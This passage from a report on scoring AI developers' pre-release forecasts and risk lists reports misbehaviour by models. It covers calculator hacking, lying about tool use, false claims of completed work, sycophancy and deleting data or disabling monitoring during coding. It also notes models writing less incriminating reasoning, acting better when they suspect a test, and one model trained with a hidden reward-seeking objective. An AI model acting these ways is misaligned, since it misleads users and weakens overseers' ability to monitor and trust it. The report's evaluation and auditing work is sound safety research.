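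The March filing date also seems slightly inconsistent with the release date. The researchers say the filing came before release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The measurement period was due to start seven days after release and started on 12 March, which also suggests a release on the 5th. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, and the real rates didn't exist yet on either date. But where outcomes arrive within hours, an assessor would need to resolve a discrepancy like this before giving any credit.

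The system card contains an earlier set of forecasts, which OpenAI presented as a pilot. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 would violate the harassment policy in 46.6 of every 100,000 replies (99.9534% compliance). The card includes forecasts for all 11 categories of forbidden content, and Williams and colleagues later measured a higher rate than forecast in 10 of them. The median error was about 1.9, compared with about 1.6 for the April forecasts of the same categories. This comparison is rough because the measurements seem to have changed in between. GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content is 59.5 per 100,000 in the card and 88.7 in the later paper.

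### Splitting the error

A simulation can mispredict a model's behavior because it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. Those conversations reflect how people used the new model, so any gap between the simulated and real rates in that run must come from the simulated conditions or from chance. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on old and new conversations shows the effect of changed usage.

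The two errors multiply. Suppose a team forecasts 20 cases per 100,000 from old conversations, gets 30 when it repeats the simulation with new ones, and then finds a real rate of 60. Changed usage made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and poor simulation by a further factor of 2, so the total error is a factor of 3. If the old conversations had given 45 instead, changed usage would have made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.5, partly cancelling the simulation error. The total error would then be a factor of only 1.33, even though the simulation was no more accurate.

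For GPT-5.4, poor simulation caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled the model's replies through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, which is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can foresee what users will do. But the software difference doesn't fully explain the error for calculator hacking, because lying about tools also depends on how the simulated tools behave, and the forecast for that was nearly perfect.

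Developers may also be able to reduce the error from changed usage. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from December and January, while the real rates came from March. Williams and colleagues found in weekly figures for earlier models that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing a model's instructions during that time, but it's still a reason to use the most recent conversations available.

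Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. An agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. So they had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated record and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

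### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside assessors rarely have access to a developer's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time. Forecasts from WildChat are better than guessing, but much less reliable than forecasts from the developer's own data.

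The public conversations can reveal a failure that didn't exist when the conversations took place. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, did it about as often on WildChat as it had with real users. Old conversations are much less useful for predicting behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. For six such categories, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

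Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer on its own gives a grader little evidence of doubts expressed in the model's reasoning.

The same conversations can be used to compare companies, which can't be done with a developer's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. The researchers note that GPT-5.4 may favour models made by OpenAI, its own developer.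 They also suspect that both methods may be measuring general quality instead of the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. An outsider could have made the WildChat forecasts, but only OpenAI could check them, because only OpenAI knew the real rates. If a developer published its real rates after each release, outsiders could score their own forecasts and compare them with the developer's.

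### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI kept publishing forecasts after GPT-5.4, but it has been slower to publish checks of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two days after the researchers first saw how accurate the GPT-5.4 forecasts had been. It describes the method as experimental and warns of "significant biases" in some estimates. For example, it forecast more fabricated facts but suggested that the software that removes personal details from conversations might be causing false alarms.

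OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses a more careful procedure, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 so that any bias the two share cancels out. It forecast that Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, this could produce about two false alarms, so one or two of the four forecasts may be noise.

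The card also reports a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These errors come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so they include the effect of imperfect simulation but not of changes in how people use the model, and they don't measure the accuracy of the forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card because the simulation had changed too much since, and that it would prioritise such checks in future.

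The harassment figures show how serious this problem is. The GPT-5.5 card forecast about 56 per 100,000, and the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6. Most of this sixfold drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, because the later card doesn't list harassment among the significant changes and forecasts about as much forbidden content overall as before. A developer that wants its forecasts to count as evidence of understanding should keep the old graders and simulation software, and run them once more after the next release. It can still improve the method if it runs the old and new versions side by side for one release.

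OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts misbehaviour only in OpenAI's internal coding work. Its sections on forbidden content and alignment include no simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and no check of the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the coding simulation, 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks were flagged for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. If the flags were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

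Two doubts about that result matter more than chance. The first is that the graders rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the graders didn't recognise. The second is that Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, though a model could have suspected a test without saying so. In the earlier ChatGPT study, by contrast, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. An assessor can't assume that newer models will find simulations as realistic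 as GPT-5.2 did.

One later forecast has been partly checked. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour in internal coding work than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports finding an increase of similar size when it monitored staff using the model. But some of the conversations in the simulation came from staff using an almost finished version of Sol, so the forecast partly covered use that had already begun.

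### Whether a good simulation shows understanding

A team makes these forecasts by running the new model and counting how often it misbehaves, which doesn't require a theory of why it does. Someone who had received GPT-5.4 from another company the day before could have run the same simulation and forecast the same tripling in lying about tools. Hubinger's objection that people can predict a model without understanding it applies here too. The administrator of Chan's prediction test would probably forbid the simulation, since it comes close to running the test questions in advance.

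A good simulation can still warn a developer before release that a behaviour is about to become much more common, and a team that has split its errors has some idea how far to trust its measurements. But this knowledge is about the average case. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it can't reveal a failure that depends on something no past user has done.

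In some of the later work, OpenAI also tried to explain the misbehaviour. When the GPT-5.5 simulation showed slightly more misbehaviour in coding, OpenAI sorted the flagged cases by what the user had wanted and what the model had done wrong. It traced much of the increase to a few habits, such as treating existing work as the model's own, or making changes when the user had only asked a question. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings was partly the cause. OpenAI reached both explanations after seeing the results, but the second can be tested. If it is right, serious flags should become rarer at lower settings and more common when the instructions urge the model to keep going. OpenAI has already observed that such instructions can make the problem worse.

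A team could show more understanding by writing down what it expects before it runs the simulation. For each category, it would record the rate it expects, the reason for any change, and something else that should be true if that reason is right. Twenty entries would take a few people an afternoon.

Suppose Alder, the invented team from earlier, expects lying about tools to rise from 65 per 100,000 to around 200 because new training tasks rewarded the model for finishing even when a tool had failed. If that explanation is right, the rate should rise in conversations with a failed tool and stay near 65 in the others. If a tenth of conversations include a failed tool, an overall rate of 200 would then mean a rate of about 1,400 in that tenth. Alder can check this by sorting the simulated replies by whether a tool failed and comparing the rates in the two groups. If the rate is 200 in both,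 Alder's explanation is wrong even though its forecast was correct.

The team can then keep two scores. Comparing the staff's expectations with the simulation shows how well the staff know their model, and comparing the simulation with real use shows how well the team can measure it. The staff's expectations should also be more accurate than a forecast that reuses the last model's rates. Evidence will build up slowly, because only 11 categories changed much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. At that pace, a team that predicts the direction of change correctly 70% of the time would need about four releases to make the 37 predictions needed to distinguish it from coin-flipping, and more if several categories change for the same reason. Also forecasting the simulated behaviour of unreleased versions would speed this up.

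The same method can test whether staff know how to fix a problem. Alder could remove the reward for finishing after a tool failure, retrain the model, and forecast that the simulated rate of lying will fall back to about 65. Retraining takes far more than an afternoon, but developers retrain their models often anyway, and the team would learn whether its forecast was right before releasing the new version.

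## Marking a pre-release list of risks against later incidents

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, but scoring those forecasts can't show whether it missed other kinds of misbehaviour. A pre-release risk list shows whether the team was worried about the right things. An assessor can mark it some months later by counting how many of the incidents were on the list. Chemical engineers began checking their own lists this way in the 1980s, and hospitals have done so more recently, so there is some evidence about typical scores.

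### Matching incidents to entries

The assessor needs the list as it stood on the day of release. Teams often update a risk list after an incident, so the current copy will look better than the original. If the team didn't save a copy then, the assessor can usually recover that version from the file's edit history, or use the risks in the system card.

Someone who didn't write the list then collects all the incidents from a fixed period, such as the six months after release, using logs, complaints and news reports. The assessor should choose the period in advance so that the collector can't stop after a run of incidents that suits the team. The collector merges duplicate reports and describes in a sentence or two what the system did in each incident, in what situation, and what harm followed.

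Two people separately compare every incident with the list and give it one of three marks:

- **Precise match:** someone who had read only the entry could have written a test that would have caught this failure.
- **Broad match:** the entry includes the incident but is too general to suggest such a test.
- **No match:** nothing on the list includes the incident.

For example, "the model may misrepresent its work" is a broad match for calculator hacking, and "the model may do sums in its browser and call them searches" is a precise one. When a match is doubtful, the assessor can show the entry to an engineer who hasn't heard about the incident, ask them to write a test for it, and check whether the released model fails.

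The two markers will often disagree. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two researchers independently match two lists of risks at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.48:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

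Suppose two markers each find a match for 12 of 20 incidents, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. They would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Both researchers had trouble with partial matches. For instance, one list had "Unaware of patient transport needs", while the other had a more general failure to notice patients' special requirements. The researchers added a category for partial matches, marked the lists again, and discussed the remaining disagreements until they reached a consensus. An assessor can settle disagreements in the same way, but should report the kappa from before the discussion, because afterwards the markers agree about everything.

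A developer could also check incidents against the list as they arrive. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic where a safety officer checked whether problems that staff had reported as new were already in the clinic's database of failure modes.

### Coverage and padding

Coverage is the share of incidents that the list named, whether broadly or precisely. Precise coverage counts only the precise matches. Suppose the invented teams, Alder and Birch, release their identical coding assistants, and both have the same 20 incidents. Alder's list named 12 of the incidents, 7 of them precisely. Birch copied Alder's list and added six vague entries, such as "may make mistakes" and "may cause harm if misused".

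| Measure | Alder's list | Birch's padded list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 24 | 30 |
| Coverage | 12 of 20 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Precise coverage | 7 of 20 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Entries that came true | 10 of 24 (42%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

Birch's extra entries improve its coverage but don't help anyone decide what to test. They also raise the share of its entries that came true, because something as vague as "may make mistakes" is almost certain to happen. Precise coverage reveals the padding, since only 7 of Birch's 19 matches are precise, compared with 7 of Alder's 12.

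A team could also pad its list with specific entries. A language model can write a thousand of them in a few minutes, and some will precisely match an incident by luck. The share of entries that came true helps reveal this padding. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, call this share discrimination and warn that it may be fairly easy to list a large number of possible dangers. If a list of 1,000 entries precisely named 14 of the 20 incidents but only 30 entries ever came true, it gave the team little help in deciding what to test. The assessor could instead ask each team to pick its 25 most important entries before release, and then mark only those.

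The assessor can also mark the list against 20 incidents from a different developer's product. If Alder's list covers 12 of Alder's own incidents and 4 of the other developer's, it probably contains some knowledge of Alder's system. If Birch's list covers 19 of Birch's own and 18 of the other developer's, it would fit almost any AI system. As with forecasts, the assessor should also compare the team's list with a simple baseline, such as the previous model's list or one that an outside language model writes from public information.

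Taylor and colleagues define a second version of coverage that weights each source of risk by its expected loss. Suppose users lost 30 hours of work to the 12 incidents Alder named and 90 hours to the 8 it didn't. Alder's coverage weighted by losses is then only 30/120, or 25%. A single serious incident can dominate this figure, so it is best to report both versions.

Twenty incidents is also a small sample. Even if they are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Alder's precise coverage runs from about 18% to 57%. Incidents with the same cause are not independent, so the assessor should also calculate coverage with each failure mode counted once.

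### Vague entries in real lists

Many published risk lists look more like Birch's additions than Alder's original. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, and most of these still contained the template's request for information. Typical entries in the remaining sections included "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

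Developers also copy each other's lists. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues think this may be because many models are modified versions of older ones. An assessor should credit good coverage in a copied list to whoever wrote the original.

Rao and colleagues then compared the kinds of risk developers mentioned with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports.

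| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote a lot about faults in the model and very little about people using it to harm others. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That could broadly match the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but nobody could have worked out from it what to test. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry specify the situation in which harm might occur.

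This comparison doesn't give a coverage score for any one developer, because the cards and the incidents mostly concern different models. News reports also probably cover more scams and deepfakes than small technical faults. But an assessor could use the same categories to look for gaps in one developer's list.

Accounting researchers have studied vague and specific risk lists in company filings. Since 2005, US regulators have required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Companies have a reason to list every possible risk, because investors may sue over one they left out. But John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors, so even lists with much standard wording contain some information. In 2016, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific the risk sections were by counting details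 such as names, places, dates and sums of money. Investors reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better at assessing those companies' risks.

These results support giving more credit for specific entries, but a strong reaction from investors suggests they learned something, not that the listed risks later came true. Counting names and numbers would also be a bad way to mark an AI developer's list, because the team could easily add irrelevant ones.

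### Listed risks that never happen

Fourteen of Alder's 24 entries matched no incident. Some of these risks may have been imaginary, but others may have been too rare to show up in six months, and Alder may have prevented some because they were on the list.

The assessor can sometimes find out whether a listed risk was real by removing the safeguard in a test. Suppose Alder's list said that the assistant might delete backups to free up disk space, so Alder added a permission check. If the assistant tries to delete backups in 6 of 200 tests without the check and succeeds in none with it, the risk was real and Alder deserves credit for the entry. If Alder fixed the problem through training instead, the assessor can test an earlier version of the model.

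Prevention also distorts coverage, because a team can get a lower score for acting on its own list. Suppose a team foresees 15 of the 20 failures that its model would otherwise have had, and prevents 12 of those 15. Eight failures still happen, and only three of them were on the list, so its coverage is 38%. A team that foresaw the same 15 and prevented none would score 75%. If tests confirm that the 12 prevented failures were real, the assessor can add them to both the listed failures and the total, which raises the first team's coverage to (3 + 12) / (8 + 12), or 75%.

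Sometimes the failure did happen but nobody reported it. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) cites a comparison in which hospital reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. If a developer keeps poor logs, some risks on its list may seem never to have happened even though they did. The assessor should ask how the developer looks for incidents before comparing its coverage with another developer's.

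### Comparing predicted and actual severity

Many teams rank the risks on their list, and an assessor can check whether the ones they ranked highest did the most harm. One way is to take the listed risks that occurred, rank them by predicted severity and again by actual harm, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of risks and *d* is the difference between a risk's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five listed risks occurred, and the ones the team ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 came 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in actual harm. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A random ranking of five risks would score at least 0.8 about 7% of the time, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

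Shebl and colleagues compared reported incidents with the results of failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which a team divides a process into steps and asks how each step could fail. The team scores every failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect. In 2009, teams at two English teaching hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They gave most of the failures that matched real incidents a severity of 5 to 7, but the staff who reported those incidents had rated them all as causing minor harm or none. The teams' scores did not correlate significantly with the reporters' ratings, either for severity or for how likely the problem was to happen again.

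The teams may still have been right about the danger. Shebl and colleagues suggest that team members may have assumed the worst, whereas the people reporting an incident already knew how it had turned out. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous dose in time, the hospital will record the incident as harmless. An assessor could allow for this by asking the markers to rate both the harm each incident caused and the harm it could plausibly have caused.

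Hospitals often multiply the three scores to get a single "risk priority number" for each failure. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. The same increase in severity can also have different effects on two failures with the same product. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity, the first score, by one point gives 256 for the first set and 216 for the second.

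Multiplying scores can also hide the most severe risks. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), a team at a British cancer centre gave the risk of treating the wrong patient the maximum severity score of 10, but only 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection. The product was 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36 failure modes. An assessor should therefore compare severity and likelihood separately. If a developer wants a single number, it can state the expected number of incidents and the average cost of each, because multiplying those gives a meaningful result.

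### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic: it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

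In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

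OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Its safety tests were mostly about malicious users, and its other evaluations generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

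OpenAI published no risk list for the update, so an assessor can only give a provisional score. If the earlier discussions count as an entry, the incident was at least a broad match. It may even have been a precise match, because public tests for sycophancy already existed and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But a general worry about sycophancy is much less useful than a prediction that rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings would make it more agreeable. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone had made that prediction.

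The evidence that OpenAI had discussed the risk also comes from OpenAI after the event. Georgetown Law asked what internal messages and documents would show the company knew before 25 April. An assessor should see dated notes before giving full credit, since people often misremember what they expected.

Coverage alone would make this case look like a success, because the team had thought of the failure that occurred. The assessor should therefore also record, for each important entry, whether the team tested for it before release and what the team did with the result. OpenAI ran no test for this failure. Its only evidence was the testers' impressions, and it gave them less weight than the favourable numbers. A feeling that something is slightly off is also hard to act on, which is another reason to ask testers what they think might go wrong and in which conversations.

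OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions or an indirect measure. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI did report results from a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card that August.

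### What hospitals and chemical plants found

A team that names 60% of its later incidents has done about as well as hospital teams do. Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' lists with 22 incidents from the hospitals' records and found that the teams had named 13 (59%). Gilmore and Rowbottom's team, which studied radiotherapy for lung cancer, named 25 of 38 incidents (66%). Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a similar radiotherapy study whose list named 20 of 33 (61%).

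These teams had some advantages over an AI developer. They were describing established treatments that change slowly, and some members may have remembered the incidents, since the antibiotic incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, before the teams met. A developer listing the risks of a new model can't rely on memory to the same extent, so coverage of 60% before release would probably be more impressive than it was in the hospitals. The studies also counted an incident as named if its type was on the list, which is closer to broad coverage than to precise coverage.

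The teams tended to overlook failures to act. Of the nine antibiotic incidents that nobody had foreseen, seven were missed doses, so one extra entry for missed doses would have raised coverage from 59% to 91%. The radiotherapy team didn't foresee 13 incidents, including six delays, three problems with appointment times and two occasions when staff didn't take a required scan. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had mostly discussed what people might do wrong, not what they might fail to do. They suggest asking at each step what ensures that it happens. An AI developer could ask the same about its model, for example whether a coding assistant might finish a task without mentioning that a test had failed.

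Most of the incidents the radiotherapy team missed were minor, which is somewhat reassuring and is another reason to weight coverage by harm. However, none of the 38 incidents harmed a patient, so the study can't show whether the team would have foreseen a disaster.

The evidence from chemical plants is older and less direct. Engineers often use a hazard and operability study, in which a team reviews the plant's design and asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a databank, and judged which of the contributing causes this method and three others would have found. The overall figure was 55%, with 66% for physical causes, 49% for human ones and 33% for management and information.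 Maintenance errors, design errors and misunderstandings of what the plant was doing were especially hard to find.

These figures depend on the judgement of researchers who already knew what had gone wrong about what a study would have found, so the true figures could well be lower. The researchers also expected the methods to identify management problems mostly in general terms, which would count as broad matches. Suokas's earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared real analyses with accidents and with independent analyses of the same workplace. Suokas found obvious gaps and attributed them partly to search procedures that work more like rules of thumb than a complete search.

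A list's coverage also depends on the scope the team chooses. At the London service that Potts and colleagues studied, both groups worked from a diagram of tasks that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both new lists largely missed these risks. One group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, then set it aside because it didn't fit the diagram. A developer could make the same mistake by listing the ways its model might fail and leaving out the tools and permissions around it. The assessor should calculate coverage both for all incidents and for those within the team's scope, so that a narrow scope doesn't hide what the team missed.

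Even people analyzing the same process produce very different lists. The two antibiotic teams each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. Potts and colleagues asked two groups of five people, matched by profession, to list the risks of the same service on the same day. One group spent two hours on a method based on "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72. Only 17 of the first group's risks had a full match on the other list, and another 11 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the second group gave its highest rating had a full match on the first group's list.

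Some of this difference must come from the methods and the time allowed, but the antibiotic teams used the same method and still disagreed. So a developer's coverage may depend a good deal on who attended the meeting. An easy remedy is to have two groups write lists separately and then compare them. The combined list will usually cover more than either one, and the overlap helps estimate how many risks both groups missed.

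## Estimating the failure modes nobody has found

If two groups list a model's risks separately and nearly every entry appears on both lists, there is probably little left to find, but if the lists share few entries, both groups have probably missed a lot. An assessor can use this overlap before release to estimate how many risks both groups missed. Planting known flaws and counting clean test runs also help to show what a team may have missed. All three methods tend to underestimate how much that is.

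### Comparing two separate searches

Suppose one team finds 40 failure modes in a model and another finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding everything else, it has found 30% of all the failure modes there are, so the total must be 30/0.3 = 100. In symbols, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ failure modes and share *m*, the estimated total *N* comes from

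*m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here that is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 still to be found. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch.

With only 12 shared failure modes, chance alone makes the estimate rough. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 75 to 145.

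Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because a failure mode that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. Suppose a model has 100 failure modes, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average each team finds 35, and they share 18.5, so the estimate is 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66. The teams have found only about half of the failure modes, but the formula suggests that just 15 remain. In general,

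estimate ≈ true total / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the covariance between the two teams' chances of finding each failure mode, divided by the product of their average chances. In this example *c* is 0.0625/0.1225, or about 0.51. If the teams specialise in different kinds of failure, *c* can be negative and the estimate too high. Failure modes that neither team could ever find don't affect the estimate at all.

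Imaginary entries can also make the estimate too high. If tests show that 10 of the first team's unshared entries and 6 of the second team's aren't real, the estimate falls from 100 to 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The estimate also depends on the rule for matching entries. For the two risk lists from the London blood-thinning service, the estimated total is about 258 if only full matches count, and about 157 if partial matches count too. An assessor should therefore choose the matching rule before seeing the lists, and count only failures that someone has reproduced.

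A team working alone can get a related estimate from its own test failures. Under Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures so far. If 60 failures include 6 kinds that appeared only once, the chance is about 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this method to machine learning systems and treats the definition of a "kind" as a key step. Dividing failures more finely produces more kinds that appear only once, and so a higher estimate.

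### How well capture-recapture worked on software

In the early 1990s, Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied capture-recapture to software inspections, in which several people read the same document and look for defects. They didn't know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they were, but if they had all missed the same defects, they might have agreed with an estimate that was too low.

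Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) reported a better test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used data from software professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. For each document, they formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the groups' estimates with the true total.

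With two inspectors, the median estimate was 36% to 52% too low for three of the main versions of the method. The version that shares its assumptions with the formula above was 45% too low. If an AI team's estimate were also 45% too low, an estimate of 100 failure modes would mean a true total of about 180. With three inspectors, the same three versions were still 28% to 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that the method needs at least four inspectors.

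Briand and colleagues tried to correct the two-inspector estimate for each document by scaling it up, using the typical error on the other documents. This roughly tripled the variance of the estimates from the 45% version. The worst underestimates were still too low, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high.

For four or more experienced inspectors, they recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for *k* searchers,

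estimated total = number found + (*k* − 1)/*k* × number found by only one searcher

If four people find 58 failure modes between them, and 24 of those were each found by only one person, the estimated total is 58 + 3/4 × 24 = 76.

Other studies don't all agree on whether the estimates are too low or too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and attributed them to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development. *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* used requirements documents from a student project, with defects the students had made naturally. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they were useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

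An assessor with only two teams should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. Four people with different backgrounds would give a better estimate. Several copies of the same language model would be a poor substitute, since they would probably miss the same failure modes.

### Planting flaws and counting how many the team finds

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial faults in a program before testing it. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have presumably found about three-quarters of the real ones too. So if they have also found 45 real faults, there are probably about 60 in all:

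estimated real faults = real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found

This is the capture-recapture formula with planted faults in place of marked animals. It needs only one team of searchers, but the planted faults must be as hard to find as the real ones. John Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that people have trouble making realistic faults, and that planted ones are much easier to find. If the testers in this example were only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, the program would have 120 real faults, and the testers would have missed 75 of them instead of 15.

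Researchers at Anthropic tried an AI version in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even where those systems were mistaken. Four teams who didn't know this objective then investigated the model. Three found it, and the fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data.

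One planted flaw and four teams are too few for a reliable detection rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on new models. A different agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to read.

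### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

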